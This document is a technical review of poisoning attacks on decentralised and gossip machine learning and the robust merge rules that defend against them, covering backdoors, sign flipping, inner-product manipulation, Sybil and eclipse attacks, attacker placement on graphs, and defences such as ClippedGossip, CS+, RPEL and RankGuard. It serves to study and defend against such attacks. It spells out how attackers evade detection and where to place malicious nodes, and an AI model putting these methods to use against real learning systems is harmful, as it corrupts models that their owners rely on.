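An attacker can produce a harmful model by data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, it alters its training data and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, it changes the training procedure or writes the parameters directly. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) also distinguishes attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, while a targeted attack makes it fail in a particular way.

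Label flipping is a simple form of data poisoning. The attacker swaps the labels of two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", and trains on the result. A backdoor is a subtler attack, in which the attacker adds a small pattern, such as a white square in one corner, to some of its images and gives them all the same false label. A model trained on them assigns that label to any image with the pattern, but its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes, so its owner may not notice. Neither attack requires any knowledge of other nodes.

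Sign flipping is a simple form of model poisoning. The attacker computes an honest training step, then applies it in reverse, often enlarged. A receiver that compares several models can often spot the poisoned model as an outlier. Two papers from 2019 showed how attackers can avoid detection. Both studied systems with a central server, but researchers now also use their attacks as standard tests for decentralised learning.

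*A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced an attack that makes limited changes to many parameters. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and sends $\mu-z\sigma$. With $z=1$, the malicious model is about as far from the mean as a typical honest one. It still does damage because the honest models' deviations largely cancel out in an average, while the malicious models all deviate in the same direction. If 20 of 100 models are malicious, they shift the average of every parameter by $0.2\sigma$. The attacker can use this shift to disrupt training or plant a backdoor.

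*Fall of Empires* (2019) introduced inner-product manipulation. A merged update improves the model only if it points roughly the same way as the true descent direction, which means that the inner product of the two is positive. Let honest nodes send approximately the update $g$ and a fraction $f$ of nodes send $-\varepsilon g$. The average is then

$$(1-f-\varepsilon f)\,g .$$

With $f=0.2$, the plain average points backwards once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 4. Attackers use smaller values of $\varepsilon$ against robust merge rules. For example, the experiments in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) used $\varepsilon=0.1$, which would leave a plain average at 78% of the honest update. Two leading defences at the time of *Fall of Empires* guaranteed that the merged update would be close to the true gradient. The paper showed that this is insufficient,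 because two short vectors can be close to each other and still point in opposite directions. The attack is therefore especially damaging late in training, when gradients are small.

### A backdoor in gossip learning

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024), Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on the token-based protocol of Hegedűs and colleagues, in which nodes send slices of their models. They simulated networks of 100 and 150 nodes that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 250 images each, evenly distributed. Malicious nodes, which made up as much as 30% of the network, added a nine-pixel pattern to 20% of their images, relabelled those images as 0 and otherwise followed the protocol.

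When the researchers chose the malicious nodes at random and divided the model into many slices, honest nodes recognised ordinary digits almost as well as without an attack. But they classified 10% to 20% of the marked images as 0, which was 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. More slices weakened the backdoor, probably because the parameters that respond to the pattern were spread over many messages. When nodes sent whole models, the backdoor was much stronger, but accuracy on ordinary digits also fell, which would make the backdoor harder to hide.

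In a second set of simulations, each node had a 20% chance of being online in any round. Honest nodes learned more slowly, but with sliced models the backdoor was about as effective as before. With whole models, honest nodes started badly and then recovered most of their accuracy, and the backdoor was weaker than when nodes stayed online. The malicious nodes were offline as often as the honest ones, but a real attacker could keep its devices running. If 30% of nodes were malicious and always online, they would make up about 68% of the nodes online at any moment.

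### Untargeted attacks on a shared search engine

*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage untargeted attacks do when nodes have no defence. Each of 100 simulated nodes trained a linear model to rank search results, based on its own user's clicks. After every search, the node updated its model and sent it to seven random peers, which averaged it with their own. Twenty nodes were malicious. The researchers scored the top ten results on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

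The experiments compared three attacks. In the first, data poisoning, malicious nodes simulated users who clicked on irrelevant results and ignored relevant ones, then trained on those clicks. The second was "a little is enough". The third was inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon=10$, in which the attacker knew the victim's model and sent a copy moved backwards by ten times an ordinary training step. Merging the two models with equal weight sets the victim back about five steps.

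The table shows the average scores of honest nodes on four standard datasets after 30,000 searches, or 300 per node, when users click on all relevant results.

| Dataset | Only honest models merged | No exchange | False clicks | A little is enough | Inner-product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB30K | 0.415 | 0.326 | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| MQ2007 | 0.464 | 0.434 | 0.147 | 0.374 | 0.259 |
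| Yahoo | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.443 | 0.593 | 0.542 |
| Istella | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.483 | 0.157 |

On WEB30K, false clicks reduced the score from 0.42 to 0.09, which made the search engine useless. In every case, honest nodes ended up with a worse model than if they had never exchanged models. They could learn fairly well alone here, because 300 searches are enough to train a decent linear ranker. The loss from accepting bad models was much larger than the gain from accepting good ones.

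The attack that required the least knowledge did the most damage. The "a little is enough" attack gives up strength to stay close to the honest models, which has no benefit when there is no defence. It was also weak here because the honest nodes had almost identical models, which made $\sigma$ small. This ranking is therefore poor evidence of which attack would work best against a defence. The paper's defence, RankGuard, has each node test incoming models on its own past clicks.

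### Where in the network attackers do most harm

On a fixed graph, the damage depends on which nodes are malicious. The most obvious choice for an attacker is nodes with many neighbours. Pham and colleagues tested this choice on a network where a few hubs have most of the links. Compared with random placement, putting the malicious nodes on the hubs lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by an average of 38 percentage points and raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 48. On a small-world network, where nodes have similar numbers of links, the average differences were at most six points. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) proposed other ways to choose which nodes to compromise, such as by PageRank, a score once used to rank web pages, or by a measure that finds bridges between clusters.

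Well-connected nodes are often close together, though, and then they reach the same victims. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, compared central attackers with attackers spread as far apart as possible. They simulated 25 nodes learning to classify images of clothing, with five malicious nodes that altered their images to increase the model's error. When nodes were linked only to nearby nodes, honest nodes ended with 34.3% accuracy if the attackers were central and 20.6% if they were spread out. Random placement was nearly as harmful, with 21.4% accuracy, but took longer to do the damage. In a sparse network with hubs, central placement was the most harmful, leaving honest nodes with 19.3% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for random placement. Placement made little difference when links were random.

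Gabrielli and Tolomei looked for a rule that works on all kinds of graphs. They choose the malicious nodes that maximise

$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|H|}\,\mathbf 1_H^{\top}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}W^t\right)\mathbf 1_B ,$$

where $H$ is the set of honest nodes. This adds up, over $T$ rounds, the weight with which the attackers' perturbations reach the average honest node. Because the columns of $W$ sum to one, attackers in any position inject the same total amount. Placement determines how much of it reaches honest nodes and how much stays with the attackers.

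For example, suppose a hub has nine neighbours with no other links. Under the merge weights in this study, the hub and each neighbour give each other's models a weight of 1/10. In each round, an attacker at the hub therefore passes 9/10 of its perturbation to honest nodes and keeps 1/10, while an attacker at an outer node passes on only 1/10 and keeps the rest. Adjacent attackers also lose some of their influence on honest nodes because they pass part of their perturbations to each other. The best positions for attackers are therefore well connected and well separated, and the formula weighs both factors.

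The researchers tested this on 50 nodes, five of them malicious, over 30 rounds. The table gives the percentage of marked digits that honest nodes misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Network | Random nodes | Most neighbours | Spread out | Chosen by $\Phi_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to nearby nodes | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| A few large hubs | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
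| Ring of tightly linked groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |

Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours worked well on graphs with hubs or a core but worked less well than random placement on the other two. The optimised placement was the most harmful on all four. Differences of a few points are within the variation between runs, but most gaps on the first three graphs are much larger. The differences were smaller for an untargeted attack. On the graph with hubs, honest nodes lost 14.1 percentage points of accuracy with random placement and 20.5 with optimised placement.

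The placement of malicious nodes can also make a defence look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier evaluation of BALANCE, a defence that rejects models that differ too much from the receiver's own. Four of the 20 nodes were malicious. On a random graph, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of marked images with the original placement, and on 99.8% when the researchers changed only which four nodes were malicious. On a ring, the same change raised the rate from 16.0% to 82.4%.

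These attackers knew the whole graph, which stayed the same throughout training. Piaseczny and colleagues also tested what happens when nodes and links fail after the attacker has chosen its positions. In networks with links to nearby nodes, the honest nodes' accuracy under the most refined placement strategy rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. In networks with hubs, random placement ended up doing the most harm, except when failures were rare. Under peer sampling, links change constantly, so a good position soon loses its value, and an attacker benefits more from joining extra merges.

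### Taking part in more merges

In a push protocol, the sender decides how many models to send and to whom. Honest software might send seven per round, but a malicious node can send one to every address it knows. *BASALT* (2021), a peer-sampling protocol, measures this advantage as the force $F$ of an attack, the number of push requests a malicious node sends for each one from an honest node. Applied to models, if a fraction $f$ of nodes is malicious, their share of the models that arrive at an honest node is

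$$\frac{fF}{fF+1-f}.$$

If 20 of 100 nodes are malicious and send models at the same rate as honest nodes ($F=1$), they supply 20% of all incoming models. If each malicious node sends to all 99 others while each honest node sends to seven, $F$ is about 14 and the share rises to 78%. At that rate, a single malicious node could supply about an eighth of all incoming models. *Epidemic Learning* has this weakness because its nodes push models to their peers. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) has nodes pull models from random peers instead, so an attacker can send a model only when another node requests it.

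Nodes could limit how many models they accept from each sender, but an attacker can pretend to be many senders, which is called a Sybil attack. This works wherever it is easy to create identities. If a victim averages its own model equally with those of three honest neighbours and four fake ones, the attacker has half the weight in the merge. The fake nodes need hardly any extra computing power, because they can all send the same model.

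Identical models also suggest that the same attacker controls their senders. Werthenbach and Pouwelse therefore describe an attacker that spreads its links as evenly as possible over the network, so that few victims receive two copies. Their experiments used 99 honest nodes and allowed each node at most eight neighbours, so 13 fake identities are enough to give every honest node one malicious neighbour. Each victim then receives only one copy and cannot find duplicates by comparing its neighbours' models.

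An attacker can also corrupt the peer sampling service. Recent gossip learning relies on this service, according to *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025). In the general scheme that *RAPTEE* (2022) describes, the node that starts an exchange of addresses includes its own. A malicious node can therefore spread its address by starting many exchanges. In the worst case that *BASALT* considers, it also answers every request with a list of other malicious nodes. Honest nodes then pass these addresses on to one another. Their lists gradually fill up with malicious addresses, as *AUPE* (2026) describes.

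If nodes pull models, the addresses in their lists determine whose models they merge. A node whose list is 90% malicious gets about 90% of its models from the attacker. With pushes, the effect is indirect, because honest nodes send models to malicious nodes instead of to each other. Suppose 80 honest and 20 malicious nodes each send seven models per round, and the malicious nodes send only to honest ones. If half of the addresses in honest lists are malicious, an honest node receives an average of 3.5 honest models and 1.75 malicious ones, so a third are malicious. If 90% of the addresses are malicious, the share rises to 71%, although each malicious node still sends only seven models. The attacker also receives most of the honest models, which helps it calculate what to send next.

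In an eclipse attack, the extreme case, a node exchanges messages only with malicious nodes, so it has no honest model to compare theirs with. *AUPE* cites such an attack on Bitcoin's peer sampling. Gregoriadis and colleagues assumed unbiased peer sampling, and their malicious nodes broke the protocol only in the content of their models. The fall to 0.09 therefore happened without extra messages, fake identities or corrupted address lists.

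## Merge rules that limit what a malicious node can do

A node can protect itself by limiting how far any one received model can move its own. The most direct way is clipping, a robust merge rule that shortens the difference between a received model and the node's own to a maximum length $\tau$:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,\text{clip}(x_j-x_i,\tau),\qquad \text{clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\right)z .$$

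Here $\|z\|$ is the length of the difference over all parameters. If a received model is within distance $\tau$, the node merges it as usual. If it is farther away, the node moves toward it only as far as it would if the model were at distance $\tau$. With equal weights and no clipping, a malicious node can move a victim from 1 to 10 by sending 19. With $\tau=1$, the victim moves only to 1.5, however large a value the malicious node sends. The malicious node then needs 18 merges to move the victim to 10, and merges with honest models in between pull the victim back.

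Clipping also slows down honest nodes. If two of them hold the values 1 and 9, one plain merge moves both to 5. If each clips the difference to 1, they move only half a unit per merge, first to 1.5 and 8.5, then to 2 and 8, and need eight merges to agree. A larger threshold would speed this up, but it would also let a malicious node move its victims' values further.

### Clipping, trimming and discarding

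Other robust merge rules leave out suspicious values. Trimming sorts the received values of each parameter, drops the few highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Nearest-neighbour averaging drops the models farthest from the node's own and averages the others.

Suppose a victim's model has the value 1. The victim receives models with values 2 and 3 from honest neighbours and 34 from a malicious one, and gives all four models equal weight. The three honest models, including the victim's own, average 2.

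| Merge rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1 + 2 + 3 + 34) / 4 | 10 |
| Trimming one value at each end | (2 + 3) / 2 | 2.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging, dropping one model | (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 | 2 |
| Clipping differences to 1 | 1 + (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 1.75 |
| Clipping differences to 2 | 1 + (1 + 2 + 2) / 4 | 2.25 |

All the robust rules keep the victim's value close to 2. But trimming discards the victim's own value along with the attacker's, even though the victim's model is the only one it can be sure is honest. Clipping and nearest-neighbour averaging compare every received model with the victim's own.

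This difference matters when malicious neighbours outnumber honest ones. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) tests a ring of five honest nodes with similar data, each with two malicious neighbours. Trimming and the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, both sometimes withstood the attack. When one of the five nodes was given a third malicious neighbour, training failed across the whole ring under both rules but succeeded with clipping.

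### How much malicious weight ClippedGossip tolerates

ClippedGossip, by He and colleagues, adds clipping to D-PSGD. Each node takes its training step along a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, then exchanges models with its neighbours and merges them with clipping. Momentum smooths out the noise from training on random examples, so honest models differ less from one another. This leaves less room for attacks such as "a little is enough", in which malicious models stay within the normal spread of honest ones.

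The threshold has to balance two errors. Malicious neighbours with a total weight of $\delta$ can move a node by at most $\delta\tau$. Clipping the honest models loses at most $D^2/\tau$, where

$$D^2=\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}W_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

A higher threshold increases the first error and reduces the second, and the best compromise is $\tau=D/\sqrt{\delta}$. For the victim in the table, $D^2=(1+4)/4=1.25$ and $\delta=1/4$, so the threshold is about 2.2 and the victim moves to 2.3. As the honest models converge, $D$ shrinks and so does the threshold.

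With this threshold, each merge reduces the typical distance between the honest models and their average to at most

$$1-p+\sqrt{32\,\delta_{\max}}$$

times its previous value. Here $p$ is the spectral gap of the graph that remains when the malicious nodes are removed, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to malicious neighbours. Without an attack, the factor is the usual $1-p$. The bound guarantees progress only if

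$$\delta_{\max}<\frac{p^2}{32}.$$

Convergence slows even when the malicious weight is below this limit. At a quarter of the limit, the square root equals $p/2$, and the guaranteed number of merges roughly doubles.

When all nodes exchange models with one another, $p$ is at most 1, so the malicious weight must stay below 1/32, or 3.1%. On the 10-by-10 torus, which has a gap of 0.076, it must stay below 0.018%. A torus node gives each of its four neighbours a weight of 20%, so a single malicious neighbour has about 1,100 times the weight limit.

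The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and ClippedGossip did much better in practice than the condition guarantees. In an experiment by He and colleagues, nine honest nodes on a small torus, with two malicious nodes attached, trained models to recognise handwritten digits. With this network's gap of 0.131, the condition allows a malicious weight of only 0.05%, and each malicious neighbour had hundreds of times as much. Clipping still gave better results than the geometric median, trimming and a filter that tests models on local data, under every attack tested.

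A more basic problem with the best threshold is that a node must know which of its neighbours are malicious to calculate $\delta$ and $D^2$, and if it knew that, it could simply ignore them. For practical use, He and colleagues proposed a threshold based only on the closest models, leaving out as much weight as malicious neighbours might hold. It is usually a little lower than the best one, so it slows honest nodes slightly more. It worked well in all their tests, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

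### How many malicious neighbours any rule can tolerate

Poor connections between nodes make an attack harder to resist, whatever the merge rule. He et al. proved this with two large groups of nodes, A and B. Every node is linked to all the others in its group, but only one link joins the two groups. A single malicious node also has a link to each group. The nodes must compute the average of their numbers, and every node in A holds 0.

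In one scenario, everyone in B also holds 0, the malicious node pretends to be the gateway to another group that holds 1, and the true average is 0. In the other, everyone in B holds 1, the malicious node imitates a group that holds 0, and the true average is 0.5. In both scenarios, the nodes in A receive values from one outside group that holds 0 and one that holds 1, and the real group cannot be distinguished from the fake one. Any rule must therefore be off by at least 0.25 in one of the scenarios, although the attacker controls only two links in the network.

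*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) derives how much malicious influence a merge rule can tolerate on a given graph. It measures how well connected the honest nodes are by the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and $-1$ for each link. If every neighbour gets a merge weight of $w$, the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement shrinks by a fraction $w\mu_2$ in each merge. Let $b$ be the largest number of malicious neighbours of any honest node.

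Gaucher and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee an improvement on all graphs with a given $\mu_2$ and $b$ if

$$2b\ge\mu_2 .$$

Adding honest neighbours helps only if it raises $\mu_2$. If every node is linked to every other, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest nodes, so the guarantee fails once a third of the nodes are malicious. This is the classical limit for reaching agreement among unreliable computers.

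Their own rule, CS+, comes close to this limit by clipping every difference to the length of the $2b$-th largest one. At most $b$ of the $2b$ largest differences can come from malicious neighbours, so at least $b$ honest models are at least as far away as the threshold. A malicious model therefore cannot move the node further than these honest models do. In the earlier example with one malicious neighbour, the differences are 1, 2 and 33, so the victim clips the 33 to 2 and moves to 2.25. The node needs to know an upper limit on the number of its malicious neighbours, but not which neighbours are malicious.

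CS+ provably works if $4b<\mu_2$. The same method of proof also gives better limits for older rules, including ClippedGossip with its ideal threshold.

| Rule | Condition | Malicious share tolerated if all nodes are linked | One malicious neighbour on the 10-by-10 torus exceeds the limit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, original proof | $\delta_{\max}<p^2/32$ | 3.1% | 1,100 |
| ClippedGossip, new proof | $8b<\mu_2$ | 11% | 21 |
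| Dropping the $b$ farthest models | $8b<\mu_2$ | 11% | 21 |
| CS+ | $4b<\mu_2$ | 20% | 10 |
| Limit for any rule | $2b<\mu_2$ | 33% | 5 |

CS+ thus comes within a factor of two of the best possible condition, the one-third limit. If nodes could identify which differences came from honest nodes, they could reach this limit by clipping at the $b$-th largest of those differences. Whether a rule can reach it without this information is an open question.

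The torus is so poorly connected ($\mu_2=0.38$) that none of these results protects a node with even one malicious neighbour. An attack on the torus could still fail, because the impossibility proof only shows that some graph with the same numbers is vulnerable. Random links help far more than grid links. In a large random graph where every node has $d$ honest neighbours, $\mu_2$ is about $d-2\sqrt{d-1}$, so CS+ can tolerate one malicious neighbour per node once each node has about 11 honest ones.

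Like ClippedGossip, CS+ gives up some speed. The guaranteed rate at which disagreement shrinks is proportional to $1-4b/\mu_2$, so at half the tolerable number of malicious neighbours, agreement can take about twice as many merges as with none. Each merge also lets malicious nodes shift the honest nodes' average a little, and these shifts accumulate. After many merges, the honest nodes may agree closely on a value farther from the original average than their models were at the start.

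An attacker can exploit this slow agreement. In the dissensus attack by He and colleagues, a malicious node sends each victim a model that pulls it in the opposite direction from its honest neighbours' models, which can exactly cancel a plain merge. Gaucher and colleagues' attack instead pushes nodes apart along the pattern of disagreement that fades slowest, and so tends to split the graph at its weakest point. In their test on handwritten digits, it did more damage than dissensus to ClippedGossip and to the rule that drops the farthest models, but CS+ was highly resilient.

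### Why a filter may reject honest nodes

Robust rules can also shut out honest nodes with unusual data. He and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing the rules with no malicious nodes. They used two groups of ten nodes, again joined by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9, so each group needed the other's models to learn all ten digits.

With trimming, the geometric median or the filter that tests models on local data, the nodes in the first group reached only 50% accuracy. The node at the end of the connecting link received about nine similar models from its own group and one very different model from the other group, which it discarded. With clipping, the other group's model still changed the node's own model a little in every round, and the first group learned as well as it did with plain averaging.

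Adding a second link between the groups nearly doubled the spectral gap, but the three filters stayed at 50%. The researchers also tried bucketing, in which a node averages random pairs of models before filtering them, so that an unusual model stands out less. Bucketing helped trimming but hardly helped the other two filters. Only bucketing and the extra link together brought all three above 50%.

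The two groups' models can diverge even if the groups have similar data. In a test on photographs, again with no attackers, trimming and the geometric median gave each group a model with over 80% accuracy. The average of all 20 models had less than 30% accuracy, because the groups had reached different solutions that don't work when averaged.

No filter can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose eight of ten nodes report 0 and two report 1. The correct average is 0 if those two are malicious and 0.2 if all ten are honest. A rule that uses only these numbers gives the same result in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.1 in one of them. This unavoidable error grows as the honest nodes' data differ more.

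In training, it appears as an error floor. Up to constant factors, He and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient of ClippedGossip approaches

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}H^2}{p^2}$$

instead of zero, where $H^2$ is the heterogeneity of the honest nodes' data. More rounds of training don't lower this floor. For the same malicious weight and the same data, it is about 170 times as high on the 10-by-10 torus as in a fully connected network. Gaucher and colleagues found that merging several times between training steps lowers the floor, so that it grows with $1/p$ instead of $1/p^2$. The number of merges this takes also grows with $1/p$, so a poorly connected network has to send many more messages for the extra accuracy.

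### Identifying malicious nodes and cutting them off

If nodes could identify the attackers, they could cut them off and train as if there had been no attack. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, developed a method that does this in three phases:

1. The nodes train for a while with an existing robust rule such as ClippedGossip, so that the honest models become similar.
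2. Each node computes two gradients on separate halves of some data it has held back, and sends both to its neighbours. The neighbours use them to decide which nodes to cut off.
3. The nodes continue with ordinary training and averaging over the remaining links.

In the second phase, a node robustly estimates the typical gradient, subtracts it from each neighbour's two gradients, and multiplies the two deviations. For an honest neighbour, the deviations are mostly independent noise, so the product is about as likely to be negative as positive. For example, deviations of 0.1 and −0.2 give −0.02. A neighbour that trains on corrupted data deviates in the same direction both times, so the product is positive. For example, deviations of 2 and 2.1 give 4.2. With many parameters, the node uses an inner product instead.

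The node also uses this symmetry to choose the score above which it cuts neighbours off. If one neighbour scores below −3, then probably about one honest neighbour scores above 3 by chance. If ten neighbours in total score above 3 and the node cuts them all off, about a tenth of those removed would be honest. The node chooses the lowest cut-off that keeps this estimated share below a set level.

When links are cut in one direction, the columns of the gossip matrix no longer all sum to one, so some nodes gain influence over the average, as in the push example. Each node therefore tracks its own influence and rescales its training steps to compensate. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the method converges to zero error at the same rate as decentralised training without attackers.

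The proof assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. Heterogeneity then comes only from the limited number of examples on each node, so it is small, and the error floor of ClippedGossip would also be low. The result therefore doesn't remove the floor where it is highest, in networks whose honest nodes have very different data. In such a network, an honest node with unusual data would deviate in the same direction both times, like a malicious one.

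The method also requires malicious nodes to make up less than half of the network and to have detectably different gradients during the test. An attacker could send honest gradients during the test and attack afterwards. A node may also wrongly cut off honest neighbours. If it has few malicious neighbours, the theorem limits these wrongful cuts to $2(\log m)^3$ in a large network of $m$ nodes. For 1,000 nodes that is about 660, so the guarantee is useful only in much larger networks with many links per node.

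### Pulling models from random peers

All these guarantees depend on where the malicious nodes are, because a fixed graph may surround some honest nodes with attackers throughout training. Drawing new neighbours each round avoids this. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* introduced Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), in which each node requests models from $s$ random peers per round and combines them with its own using a robust rule.

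The number of malicious peers in one draw follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red cards in a hand dealt from a shuffled pack. If $M$ of $n$ nodes are malicious, an honest node meets exactly $k$ of them with probability

$$\Pr(k)=\frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{n-1-M}{s-k}}{\binom{n-1}{s}} .$$

When 10 of 100 nodes are malicious and each node draws 15 peers, a draw includes 1.5 malicious peers on average. But the 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws in 200 rounds, and the defence should hold in the worst one. The chance that some node draws seven malicious peers at least once is about 50%, and the chance that some node draws eight or more is about 3%. The researchers therefore set the merge rule to tolerate seven malicious models out of 16, or 44%, although only 10% of the nodes are malicious. With more than 10 malicious nodes, the worst draw would be more than half malicious and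 the robust rule would fail.

For a fixed malicious share, the sample size $s$ has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so the network sends on the order of $n\log n$ models per round instead of the $n^2$ needed for every node to contact every other. In a simulation of 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them malicious, drawing 30 peers was enough to keep an honest majority in every draw over 200 rounds. That is 3 million models per round, compared with about 10 billion if all nodes exchanged models. The theorem requires far more peers, about 635, to guarantee the same result with 95% probability.

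The researchers tested RPEL on unevenly distributed data against the sign flipping, inner-product manipulation and "a little is enough" attacks. The merge rule first averages each received model with the models most similar to it and then trims the results.

| Task | Nodes | Malicious | Peers per round | Malicious share allowed for in a merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 10% | 15 | 44% |
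| Handwritten digits | 30 | 20% | 15 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20 | 15% | 6 | 43% |

Accuracy on digits was very high in both settings. On photographs it came close to 75%, about as good as when every node contacted all 19 others, with less than a third of the traffic. RPEL also withstood attacks better than robust rules on fixed random graphs with the same number of links, especially when there were few links. The worst-performing honest node did better too, because no node was permanently connected to bad neighbours.

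Heterogeneity still leaves an error floor. If $k_{\max}$ is the number of malicious models the merge allows for, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is, up to constant factors,

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k_{\max}+1)\,\sigma^2}{(s+1)\,T}}+\frac{k_{\max}+1}{s+1}\,H^2 .$$

The first term, from sampling noise, vanishes as training continues, but the second doesn't contain $T$, so it stays the same. In the 100-node example with 15 peers, its factor is 8/16, or 0.5. If every node contacted all the others, the factor would be 11/100, or 0.11. Small samples therefore reduce traffic but may leave a larger permanent error when the nodes' data differ, although the accuracy tests did not show such a loss. The permanent error cannot disappear completely, because even with a trusted server, the error from heterogeneity is at least proportional to the malicious share of nodes.

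RPEL needs synchronous rounds, and every node must be able to reach every other with equal probability. On an open network it therefore depends on peer sampling that attackers cannot bias.

### Testing received models on local data

In gossip learning, models arrive one at a time, so a node can't compare a new model with others to tell whether it is an outlier. RankGuard, the search-engine defence by Gregoriadis and colleagues, instead checks whether a received model fits the user's past clicks better than the node's current model does.

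For each past search $q$, the node calculates how well each of the two models predicts which results the user preferred. Users tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, so a click counts for more if the user chose a result despite its low position. Let $X_q$ be the received model's score minus the current model's score. The node then computes a standard test statistic and turns it into a merge weight:

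$$t=\frac{\sqrt{|Q|}\,\bar X}{s_X},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}},\qquad w^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{own}}+\alpha\,w_{\text{received}} .$$

Here $|Q|$ is the number of past searches, $\bar X$ is the mean of the differences and $s_X$ is their standard deviation. If the two models do equally well, $t$ is 0 and both get equal weight. Suppose the received model is worse by an average of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 searches, $t$ is −1 and the received model gets a weight of 1.8%. After 400 searches, the same average difference is stronger evidence that the received model is worse, and its weight falls to 0.03%. Unlike a model's age, this weight doesn't depend on anything the sender reports about its model.

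The researchers compared RankGuard with five other defences in the simulations described earlier. Two of them, FLTrust and ZenoPS, train briefly on the node's own clicks and check whether the received model points in a similar direction. The other three are clipping, dropping the farthest models and trimming. These need several models to compare, so nodes collected seven before each merge, and the researchers told them the true share of malicious nodes. For comparison, nodes on WEB30K scored 0.326 when they trained alone and 0.415 when they merged only honest models.

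| Defence on WEB30K | False clicks | A little is enough | Inner-product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |
| FLTrust | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| ZenoPS | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.308 |
| Clipping | 0.366 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Dropping the farthest models | 0.347 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| Trimming | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |

RankGuard was the only defence that clearly kept collaboration worthwhile under all three attacks. Against the "a little is enough" attack, trimming and dropping the farthest models both did worse than no defence. The attack places malicious models closer to the average than many honest ones, so these rules tend to keep the malicious models and discard honest ones. Small groups of models are also risky in themselves. If a fifth of all arriving models are malicious, about 15% of groups of seven contain three or more malicious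 models.

When users clicked on all relevant results, RankGuard reached nearly the same score with anywhere from 0 to 50% of nodes malicious. The one-third limit doesn't apply here because it concerns nodes that can only compare models with one another, and a click history provides independent evidence. But when users looked for a single result and half the nodes were malicious, inner-product manipulation caused learning to stall at a score of about 0.25.

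RankGuard needs little history to detect crude attacks. It always rejected the inner-product manipulation used in these experiments after 10 searches, and a version ten times weaker after about 40. Testing a linear model against 1,000 past searches took 0.13 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for FLTrust and ZenoPS. The time grows with the length of the history, and a node has to repeat the test for every model it receives.

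Giving honest models little weight also slows learning. Gregoriadis and colleagues proved that if nodes give received models an average weight of one half, RankGuard has the same convergence bound as EL-Local with one recipient per round. If the average weight is 0.1 and doesn't vary, the bound is the same as if each node sent its model to 0.22 peers per round. The proof assumes the same average weight between all pairs of nodes, which no longer holds once nodes accept honest models and reject malicious ones.

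### When an attacker knows the test

A defence that tests models on fixed data is vulnerable to an attacker who knows the data. Gregoriadis and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's current model and its whole click history. The attacker first trains a model on that history until it passes the test easily. It then changes the model to push the victim away from what the victim would learn next, while keeping the calculated merge weight close to 1.

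This attack left honest nodes with worse models than if they had trained alone. Honest nodes also rejected each other's models, which scored worse than the malicious ones because they had not been fitted to the receiving node's click history. After 175 searches per node, the ranking score was 0.28.

The researchers countered the attack by testing each received model on a new random 20% of the history. The attacker can then no longer calculate the merge weight exactly, so it cannot be sure that its model will pass. This raised the score after 175 searches to above 0.4, nearly as high as when nodes merged only honest models. The change takes effect only once a node has recorded about 80 to 150 searches, and until then the attacker has the advantage. Since the attack requires the victim's click history, keeping local data private also helps protect the node from poisoning.

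A local test depends on the quality of the local data. On Istella, with users who clicked broadly and often on irrelevant results, RankGuard scored 0.303 against false clicks, compared with 0.287 for nodes that trained alone. Clipping, which compares models with one another, reached 0.429 because the clicks were too noisy to identify good models reliably.

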